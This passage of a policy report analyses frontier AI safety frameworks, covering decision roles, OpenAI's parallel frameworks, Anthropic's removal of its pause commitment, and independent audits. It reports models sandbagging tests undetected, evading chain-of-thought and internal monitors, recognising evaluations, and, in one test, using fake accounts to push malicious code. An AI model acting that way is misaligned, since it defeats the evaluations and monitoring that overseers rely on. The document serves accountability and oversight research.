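The delay doesn't breach a commitment, because OpenAI wrote only that it "expected" to make the update. It also promised to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it, so a review that changed nothing would satisfy that promise.

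The old text is now misleading, though, because someone who read only the framework would still expect OpenAI to halt when its next model reaches the Critical level for cyber. OpenAI has already released a model at that level, so it has presumably specified the safeguards for such models. If so, the condition for ending a halt is already met, and the next model to reach that level may not trigger one.

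### Who tests, decides, checks and answers

The "responsible party" can be whoever runs the test, whoever decides what to do about the result, whoever checks that decision, or the legal entity that answers to regulators. A company can give these roles to different people. Here is how four developers fill them, using the same 2025 frameworks for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as before.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
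|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | Staff, no named team | Staff, no named team | Staff, no named team | Staff, no named team |
| Decides | Chief executive or a person they designate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies | *Empty* |
| Checks the decision | Board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Board, consulting a separate trust | An internal safety council reviews how the framework works in practice | *Empty* |
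| Answers in law | OpenAI OpCo LLC in the US; OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU | *Empty* | *Empty* | *Empty* |

xAI has the thinnest entry. Its framework referred to "risk owners" with responsibility for reducing particular risks, but didn't make clear who could stop a release. This is a common weakness, as SaferAI's low governance scores suggest.

The empty cells in the last row do not necessarily mean that the companies still have not named a legal entity. All three documents date from before California's law took effect in January 2026, and the companies may have named one elsewhere since. OpenAI named its own only in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework.

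Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a stronger position than OpenAI's advisory group. Under version 2.2, the officer and the chief executive made the decision together, and the officer also interpreted the policy and received reports of violations. Giving these jobs to one person makes it clear whom to ask. But the officer would be poorly placed to investigate a complaint about a decision they had approved. The arrangement also leaves open what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

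At OpenAI, the people who decide on releases are only loosely connected to the entities that are legally responsible for them. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's Code of Practice. The Irish company's directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. But for details of who approves a release, the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which gives the decision to the chief executive and doesn't mention the Irish company. The Irish directors thus oversee risks from a decision that someone else makes, and neither document specifies whether they could block a release in Europe. Large corporate groups often divide responsibility this way, but an auditor should still record the decision-maker and the legal entity in separate columns, so that readers of the matrix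 don't assume the company legally responsible for a release also controlled it.

The published roles also cover releases more fully than pauses. OpenAI describes in detail how the Safety Advisory Group reviews a deployment, but not who may end a halt in development. In its September post, OpenAI writes only that "we restarted" the large training run. Presumably the chief executive or a designee approved the restart, since OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions under the framework.

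OpenAI has written at least one clearer rule for pausing work, with a trigger, a deadline and a default of stopping. Under the monitoring system it described on 18 August, a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule would be better if one team had the final word, because each of the three could wait for another to act. It is also in a blog post, so OpenAI could change it without revising its framework.

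### When the experts only advise

The Preparedness Framework is quite clear about who has power at OpenAI, but much less clear about who would be to blame for a bad decision. The chief executive or a designee can overrule the Safety Advisory Group or decide without it, since OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster". The board may reverse the decision.

If the group recommends a release and the model then causes serious harm, the chief executive, the experts and the board can each defend themselves truthfully. The chief executive can say that the company's experts approved the release. The experts can say that they only gave advice, and that the chief executive knew things they didn't. The board can say that it had the power to step in but no duty to review this release.

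If the group had recommended against the release and the chief executive had gone ahead, responsibility would be much clearer, but only to people who knew about the disagreement. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees may request a summary. It doesn't promise to tell the public when its leadership overrules the group. OpenAI writes in Astra's system card that the internal report informed the group's "recommendation" and the leadership's "determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. This suggests that the group and the leadership agreed, but OpenAI doesn't explicitly state what the group recommended.

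The group's independence is also limited. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair, and members serve one-year terms that the leadership can renew. A member who kept recommending delays might not be reappointed. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but an auditor can't assume that the group's advice is free of the pressures on the executive it advises.

OpenAI has reasons for keeping this authority flexible. A chief executive who can act without the committee can stop a dangerous deployment quickly, and the framework has a fast-track process for urgent risks. One person with the final say may also feel more responsible than members of a voting committee would. Written rules can also be wrong. If OpenAI had followed its halt clause literally in August, it might have had to stop the safety training that was supposed to make Astra less dangerous. Instead, it moved its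 safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, which was probably better than what its framework called for.

This is a good argument for letting executives depart from the text, but it doesn't justify leaving outsiders to guess whether they did. OpenAI could keep its full flexibility and still publish, with each release, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, who made the final decision and whether the board reviewed it. For a halt, a named executive could sign a dated statement listing the work that will continue and why, then sign another before the paused work resumes. If that had been the rule in August, readers would know whether OpenAI, when it restarted the run, thought it was ending a halt at Critical or resuming work that its framework had never required it to stop.

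## Parallel and revised frameworks

Only one of OpenAI's two frameworks, the Preparedness Framework, has a halt clause, so whether the company had to halt work on Astra depends partly on which framework one reads. Tracing a commitment to an evaluation has to start from a fixed text, so it is much harder when a company keeps two texts at once or replaces one, and Anthropic has done both.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

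OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 states that it is the company's "Frontier AI Framework" under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which makes it the document that the law requires OpenAI to follow. The Preparedness Framework stayed in force alongside it.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Meeting legal requirements |
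| Harm in scope | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Risks with levels or tiers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Fixed action at the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | None |
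| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight |

The legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, sets a much lower bar for harm. An attack that killed 60 people would count under it but fall well short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. This difference matters when OpenAI reuses a Preparedness Framework finding, because safeguards that make a disaster with thousands of deaths very unlikely might still leave a smaller attack fairly easy.

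In February, critics accused OpenAI of ignoring the Preparedness Framework's requirement for misalignment safeguards at High cyber capability. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI presents as its framework under California's law, has no such requirement, so critics making the same accusation today would have to rely on a different document.

They might still have a case. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the legal one refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details on how it approves releases. It isn't clear how much of the Preparedness Framework, the older document, this reference makes part of the legal one. The law firm ZwillGen also notes that SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a company manages them, which could cover a promise made elsewhere.

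### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a new allegation in September, this time about the legal document. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year and of failing to publish a required risk assessment for loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for all three did not assign any of the tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework.

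OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It added that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

Under the text, OpenAI uses tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable". It records the results of its assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report and promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards "or in other reporting". These passages do not require a system card to state a tier.

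Elsewhere, OpenAI writes without qualification that it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This can't be quite right, since manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI also writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. So it should have some finding on loss of control for each model the framework covers, even if it never promised to publish the tier.

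The Model Report could settle the matter. OpenAI equates it with what California's law calls a transparency report, and ZwillGen says a developer can meet the law's transparency obligations by publishing a system card. If OpenAI's system cards serve as its Model Reports, a card with no conclusion on loss of control omits a result that belongs in the report under the framework. If the Model Report is a separate document, it may contain the tiers, and an auditor should ask to see it. OpenAI's reply mentions system cards, which makes it a little more likely that they serve as the Model Reports.

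Forlini's press account, though, wrongly reports that OpenAI has committed to different mitigations for each tier. The framework's section on mitigations lists none by tier. OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures, so a Tier 3 label on Astra would not have obliged it to do anything in particular. The missing labels are therefore less serious than they sound, but also harder to excuse, because publishing them would have burdened OpenAI very little.

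The article also reports that no section of the system cards corresponds to any of the framework's four risk categories, which is too strong. The card for GPT-6 Astra has long sections on biology and cybersecurity, under the Preparedness Framework's headings. The definitions of High and Critical in those areas closely match Tiers 2 and 3, so a reader can work out that Astra, which OpenAI designated Critical, belongs in Tier 3 for cyber offence.

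Nobody can do the same for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, but the card does contain relevant evidence. Tier 2 describes a model as capable as an expert on long, complex tasks that can also "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", including monitoring of its chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could "sometimes" evade internal monitors when OpenAI told it to carry out sabotage. This looks close to Tier 2, though "sometimes" is weaker than "reliably". OpenAI could reasonably decide either way on whether the model meets Tier 2, but it hasn't published its decision.

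The complaint about loss of control is therefore stronger than the complaint about tiers in general. The public record doesn't prove a breach of either kind. In a trace matrix, the cyber tier would be marked "partial", because the reader has to infer it, and the loss-of-control tier would be marked "not public" at best.

### What later system cards report

OpenAI appears to have kept reporting by Preparedness level since then. OpenAI writes that the card for its August update of GPT-5.6 treats the models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for a life-sciences model, has sections on the Preparedness Framework's three categories. The headings in OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 follow the same scheme.

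A reader can translate some of these levels. The table below uses the levels OpenAI gave for GPT-5.6 Sol and the levels for GPT-6.2 Astra that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Risk in the Frontier Governance Framework | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | High, so probably Tier 2 | Critical, so probably Tier 3 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High, so probably Tier 2 | High, so probably Tier 2 |
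| Loss of control | Below High for self-improvement; tier unknown | High for self-improvement; tier unknown |
| Manipulation | No tiers exist | No tiers exist |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released outside the company at the High level for AI self-improvement. The Frontier Governance Framework treats self-improvement as part of loss of control, and it is the only part whose tiers OpenAI doesn't call exploratory. Assigning a loss-of-control tier should therefore have been most "practicable" for this model.

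The evidence on evading oversight has also grown. According to the findings Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. Both abilities appear in the loss-of-control tiers.

OpenAI could clear up most of this by adding a short table to each system card that matches its Preparedness levels to the legal tiers and gives a separate finding on loss of control. It should also state which document governs when the two differ. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and writes that it is working on "a framework to codify these practices". That framework may soon give readers a third document to deal with, and it could overlap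 with the halt clause, which also governs when training may continue.

### Anthropic's voluntary policy and its legal one

Anthropic split its commitments in the same way about five months before OpenAI did. It endorsed SB 53, then published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. Anthropic describes this framework as covering cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control, with tiers for model capabilities. It calls its older and better-known Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary", for example in its announcement of version 3.0.

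| What Anthropic undertakes | Main document | Binding under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess cyber, CBRN, sabotage and loss-of-control risks using tiers | Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes |
| Publish regular Risk Reports | Responsible Scaling Policy | No |
| Have outsiders review Risk Reports | Responsible Scaling Policy | No |
| Publish a roadmap of safety goals | Responsible Scaling Policy | No |
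| Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Responsible Scaling Policy, until February 2026 | No |

Gallagher found Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. If Gallagher is right, it has the same gap as OpenAI's framework. Gallagher also argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to comply with.

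The same article predicted that other companies would follow if the most safety-conscious one treated the law as an exercise in minimising its commitments. Gallagher works for the Midas Project, which campaigns on these issues, but the prediction has held up fairly well. OpenAI's legal framework also has tiers without set mitigations.

There is a decent argument for keeping two documents. If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers will remove anything it isn't sure it can keep, but it can promise more in a separate voluntary policy. If California had made Anthropic submit the Responsible Scaling Policy itself, Anthropic might have cut the pause commitment sooner. Anthropic still cut the commitment two months after the law took effect, so the separation didn't protect it for long.

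An audit can also go wrong by leaving out one of the documents. Anthropic's compliance framework includes cyber offence among its risks, so it may well contain a commitment behind the company's cyber evaluations, even if the auditor finds none in the Responsible Scaling Policy and those evaluations look like orphan tests. A trace matrix for Anthropic or OpenAI therefore needs two extra columns, for each commitment's source document and legal status. Where both documents cover the same subject, the auditor should keep separate rows and note any differences, since merging them would hide which version is legally enforceable.

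### How the pause commitment changed

Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied a pause whenever a model's capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle.

| Version | In force from | What it committed Anthropic to on pausing | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Not to train or deploy such models without adequate measures | Required |
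| 2.1 | March 2025 | The same, in its opening summary | Required |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The same, and to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready | Required |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Core pause commitment removed | None |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate | Optional |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) open with identically worded summaries, which makes the break at version 3.0 easy to see.

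Anthropic says the sentence added in version 3.1 clarifies something that was already true. That is correct, because any company is free to pause its own work, but the sentence adds nothing an outsider could check. Someone who searched the policy for "pausing" would find it in version 3.1 and might record an action link, even though the sentence does not require Anthropic to do anything.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also added sections on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports, with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. An appendix now contains "notes" on the AI Safety Levels, which had been the core of the policy. Another appendix contains commitments related to competitors. An auditor should trace those separately, because checking a promise that depends on what rivals do also requires evidence about the rivals.

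Anthropic made many smaller changes in the months after version 3.0. In March, it published a revised policy on reporting noncompliance, which it had released internally in February. The policy gave employees more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations. Tech Jack Solutions reports that version 3.3, in May, revised thresholds and off-cycle procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, has the same main sections as version 3.0, so any changes between the two are within those sections.

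### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic gave two reasons for the overhaul. One was that the old policy had been hard to apply. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company admitted that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. The other was competition. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

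Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to write clearer ones, but a poor reason to remove the consequences of crossing them. Competition explains the removal, but it has no bearing on whether the models had become safer or whether pausing would reduce their risk. Anthropic would presumably answer that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. That may be right, but Anthropic could have foreseen it just as easily in 2023.

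In July 2024, the critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already warned that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing providers who fund billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. One case doesn't prove a general rule, but critics had considered Anthropic the company most likely to resist such pressure.

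Holden Karnofsky's defence concerns the tests. He had described the pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Under the old policy, finding such a capability could force a slowdown that would be commercially devastating while competitors kept building. A strict commitment to act on test results can therefore bias how people interpret them, by giving those people a reason to find nothing. Without the required pause, they can report a crossed threshold with much less harm to the business.

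In November, Anthropic treated its threshold for faster research as met based on a forecast, which is consistent with this. If its policy had required a pause, it would have had a strong reason to wait. But a critic could argue from the same event that Anthropic was candid because little depended on whether the threshold was met.

Both are probably true. The best solution would be to keep the consequence but have someone who wouldn't suffer from it, such as an outside reviewer, decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky's argument shows that a company shouldn't judge its own tests when a pause depends on them, but it doesn't rule out attaching consequences to the tests.

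### Records of change

Anthropic keeps the better public record. It promises to log every change on its website and in the policy itself, and it posts a redline, a copy that marks the differences from the previous version. Readers can easily see what changed, but a redline doesn't include the reasons.

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to justify only "material" updates. It will publish a changelog with its reasons within 30 days of such an update, after presenting the update to a board committee and to the directors of its Irish company for oversight. OpenAI doesn't define "material", and its legal department oversees the process. The 30 days run from the update, so OpenAI could change a rule, release a model under the new one and explain the change afterwards. Anthropic's versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 came 27 days apart in 2026. At that pace, a company with a 30-day deadline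 could replace one version with another before it had to explain the first.

The bigger weakness is that some changes never reach a changelog. In February, OpenAI narrowed its misalignment commitment through a note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, but the Preparedness Framework still has the old wording. An engineer would mark every link from that commitment as suspect until the two texts agreed.

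System cards change too. The dated log at the top of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card lists several revisions in the first month. On 9 September, OpenAI rewrote parts of the alignment section and removed a "metric comparison plot" to reduce confusion. On 22 September, it corrected health benchmark scores that a misconfiguration had distorted. The log is good practice, but seeing the deleted plot requires a copy of the original card. Auditors should save a copy of every document on the day they start.

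Outside trackers can help detect revisions to frameworks. ConductAtlas (2026) saved two versions of OpenAI's web page for the Frontier Governance Framework in early September, each with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint. OpenAI had only replaced a related link about the Hugging Face incident with one about Astra's safety. Trackers produce many false alarms like this, so a person still has to decide whether each change affects a commitment.

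### Telling adaptation from weakening

Some revisions are clearly improvements. For example, GPT-6 Astra's system card reports that OpenAI retired two biology tests it had used as temporary measures of Critical capability. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI found that some versions of the model could learn the number of correct answers from a variable's name. The other used a second AI model to score DNA designs, so a high score might only have shown that Astra could imitate that model's mistakes. OpenAI published results from a final run of both tests. Astra scored 0% on the protein test, against a threshold of 30%, and 11% on the DNA test, against a threshold of 90%.

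The most useful check on a revised commitment is to compare what the old and new versions would have required for models whose results are already public. If the new text would allow a model that the old one would have stopped, the company has weakened the commitment, whatever it calls the change. This check can miss promises about models that don't exist yet, so the auditor should also test a hypothetical one. Suppose a model needs ASL-3 security during training and the security isn't ready. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a pause in that case, while version 3.1 leaves the decision to Anthropic.

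The timing and the stated reason are worth checking as well, along with whatever replaces the old rule. Here is how three of the changes compare:

| Question | Anthropic drops the pause | OpenAI narrows the misalignment rule | OpenAI retires two biology tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the new text let through something the old one stopped? | Yes | Yes, on the stricter reading of the old text | No sign of it: Astra was far below both old thresholds |
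| Did the company decide before it had a result to worry about? | Unclear | No, it published the note with the model | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Does the reason explain the change? | Competition does, ambiguity doesn't | Disputed | Yes |
| Can outsiders check what replaced it? | Partly, through Risk Reports | No, there is no robust autonomy test | Partly: one new test has a published threshold |

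The answers won't always agree. Anthropic's change fails the replay, but outsiders can already criticise the Risk Reports it introduced, as METR did with the February report. Version 3.0 made the company more open about its reasoning but removed the most important action that reasoning could have required. A single verdict of "stronger" or "weaker" would hide this, so an auditor should record the change to each commitment separately.

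Companies could make this much easier by applying an old rule alongside its replacement for a while, as OpenAI did with the biology tests. Anthropic could state in each Risk Report whether version 2.2 would have required a pause since the previous report. This wouldn't bind the company to anything, but readers would learn how often the old promise would have mattered.

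## Independent checks of the chain

If Anthropic reported what its old pause rule would have required, readers would have to trust the report, because most of the evidence about its models and security is internal. Public documents can show what a company promised and whether it published what it said it would, but confirming the rest of a trace chain usually requires access to the company's internal records.

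### What needs inside access

OpenAI's commitment on misuse for GPT-5.3-Codex is unusually well documented, but outsiders still can't answer four questions that an auditor inside the company could settle.

| Question | What OpenAI published | What an auditor would ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| What score crossed the test threshold? | That the model crossed it on all three cyber tests | The three thresholds, in a file dated before the results |
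| Were the safeguards good enough? | A summary and some test results | The internal Safeguards Report, with the number of jailbreaks that would have been too many |
| Who approved the release, and on what advice? | The Safety Advisory Group's finding | The group's recommendation and the signed decision |
| Did the tests use the released model? | The model's name, and a note that some testers had used older models | A version number for each test and for the release |

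A file's date matters as much as its contents, because a threshold that OpenAI wrote after seeing the score wouldn't have constrained anyone. An auditor can check for this in the file's history, but usually not from a copy alone.

### Absent or only hidden

A trace matrix separates missing links from links that exist but aren't public, but redaction makes the two look alike. In the invented framework with 20 commitments, only nine had a public threshold. If the company had set the other 11 thresholds in secret, its true threshold coverage would be 100%, and if it had set none of them, it would be 45%. Unless the company mentions the missing thresholds, its public documents are the same in both cases.

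A marked redaction is better than silence because readers know something was withheld, but they can't tell whether it was a threshold or an admission that there isn't one. Companies have good reasons to withhold some things. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring didn't cover all internal use of its models, but it left the specific weaknesses out of the public version. Publishing them could have helped a misaligned model that later trained on the text. The public version does include some embarrassing episodes. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists one in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic left out anything worse.

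METR has partly solved the problem of redacted evidence by telling readers what its reports leave out. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it.

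Developers could publish a similar list with each system card, giving each withheld item's date, the commitment it belongs to and the reason for withholding it. An outside reviewer could then confirm that the items exist. The reviewer would need both the redacted and unredacted drafts, which Anthropic already gave METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

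### Testing by outsiders

The most familiar independent check is outside testing of the model. This can confirm that a test exists and that its result is right, and it sometimes reveals behaviour the model's developer hadn't seen. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, and the testing didn't settle the question.

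Some outside evaluations also rely more on the developer's information than on the evaluator's own tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a small number of its own tests, for which it had ten business days of access. It drafted the summary and approved the final text after Anthropic had the chance to edit it. METR discloses all of this, so an auditor can record which results METR produced and which it received.

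Even a thorough outside test covers only part of the chain. The testers may never learn what score would have delayed the release, or who decided that the score they measured was acceptable.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

Outsiders can also review a company's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Later claims are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models as of July was low.

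On 20 October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which they called "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could read passages that the public couldn't but did not have the evidence supporting those passages.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement is therefore hard to extend to later models. Anthropic itself acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, or could change suddenly as models grow. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1.

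The researchers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. The second criticism is more serious for tracing. If a method would probably produce the answer "low" even when the risk was high, that answer can't trigger the actions a framework requires for high risk.

Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone grading the safeguards from the public version would therefore have rated them too highly, with no way of knowing it. This is only one case, but it shows that redaction can make a public record misleading as well as incomplete.

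Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Its feedback led METR to clarify some wording and improve some of its methodology, but not to change any conclusions.

Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared the private report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Its much greater access allowed METR to question a particular threshold finding as well as the overall argument.

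METR had also agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February report, despite finding its evidence inadequate. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A trace matrix should record the reviewer's view of the conclusion separately from its view of the evidence. Otherwise, a company could cite METR's agreement as if METR had endorsed the report.

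### Reviewing compliance with the framework

A risk can be low even if the company has broken its framework, so someone also needs to check whether the company kept its commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an independent reviewer could do this. It distinguishes a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

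Homewood and colleagues suggest three designs:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Organisation charts and public documents | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice, models, code and monitoring systems |
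| Method | Compare the company with the framework's text | Check a short list of specific controls | Check a full list of controls |
| Public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company hasn't complied | No delay | Delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

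The minimalist design would do little for a trace chain because the reviewer would see little more than outsiders can, and the public wouldn't learn whether the company had passed. The other two designs are much more useful because the reviewer translates the framework into a list of controls, or specific things the company must do, and checks each one. Such a list is close to a trace matrix. An annual review is still slow for companies that revise their frameworks several times a year, so a major revision or release should probably trigger a review too.

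Independent review probably improves compliance even before the reviewer finds anything. Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and may tell reviewers about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes something similar that happened in August. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during tests, and had found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

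Independent reviews could also make OpenAI's clause about competitors easier to apply, because a review of a rival's safeguards would be much better evidence than OpenAI's own impression of them.

The costs include fees, management time and lawyers to supervise what the reviewer sees. Some costs are the same however small the review is, so they are harder for small companies to bear. Employees may be less candid in interviews or in writing. A mistaken pass could be worse than no review if it gave the board or the public a false sense of security.

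### How much an audit can confirm

Audits vary so much in depth that a reader learns very little from the label "independently audited". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of practice in January 2026, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, they take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company.

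Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Several of the authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits. But the levels are useful whoever does the audits.

The levels describe whole audits, but one can estimate from their descriptions which level each link would need:

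| What the auditor must confirm | Lowest level likely to be enough | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The reported test result is right | AAL-1 | The auditor can examine or test a particular system |
| The company tested the version it released | AAL-2 | At AAL-1, this would often rest on the company's word |
| The company set the test threshold in advance | AAL-2 | The auditor needs dated internal records |
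| The company took the required action | AAL-2 | Some actions, such as security and limits on internal use, aren't visible in the product |
| The responsible party made the decision | AAL-2 | The auditor needs decision records and staff interviews |
| The company didn't forge or hide important records | AAL-4 | Lower levels can't rule out significant deception |

AAL-2 would therefore be enough to confirm a whole chain, provided the company keeps honest records. It would have been enough to supply the missing thresholds for GPT-5.3-Codex. Deception on the scale that requires AAL-4 is a real possibility, but most gaps in the public record exist because companies don't publish the information, so an auditor could help a lot well before AAL-4 becomes possible.

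Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically if an important assumption stops being true. A new model version or a weakened safeguard might be enough to trigger a withdrawal. Engineers similarly mark a trace link as suspect after a change.

### Keeping findings secure

When auditors hold a company's confidential information, thieves can steal it from them as well as from the company. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data.

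Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

This is a strong objection to copying model weights or detailed jailbreaks to an auditor's computers, but a much weaker one to auditing a trace chain, which mostly requires thresholds, test logs, version numbers and decision records. Auditors could read these on the company's premises, with a log of every file they open, and publish the grade for each link without publishing the document it is based on.

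### Who the auditors depend on

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators whose tasks would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". Anthropic began with METR the following month. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six METR evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and that Anthropic couldn't veto their findings. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

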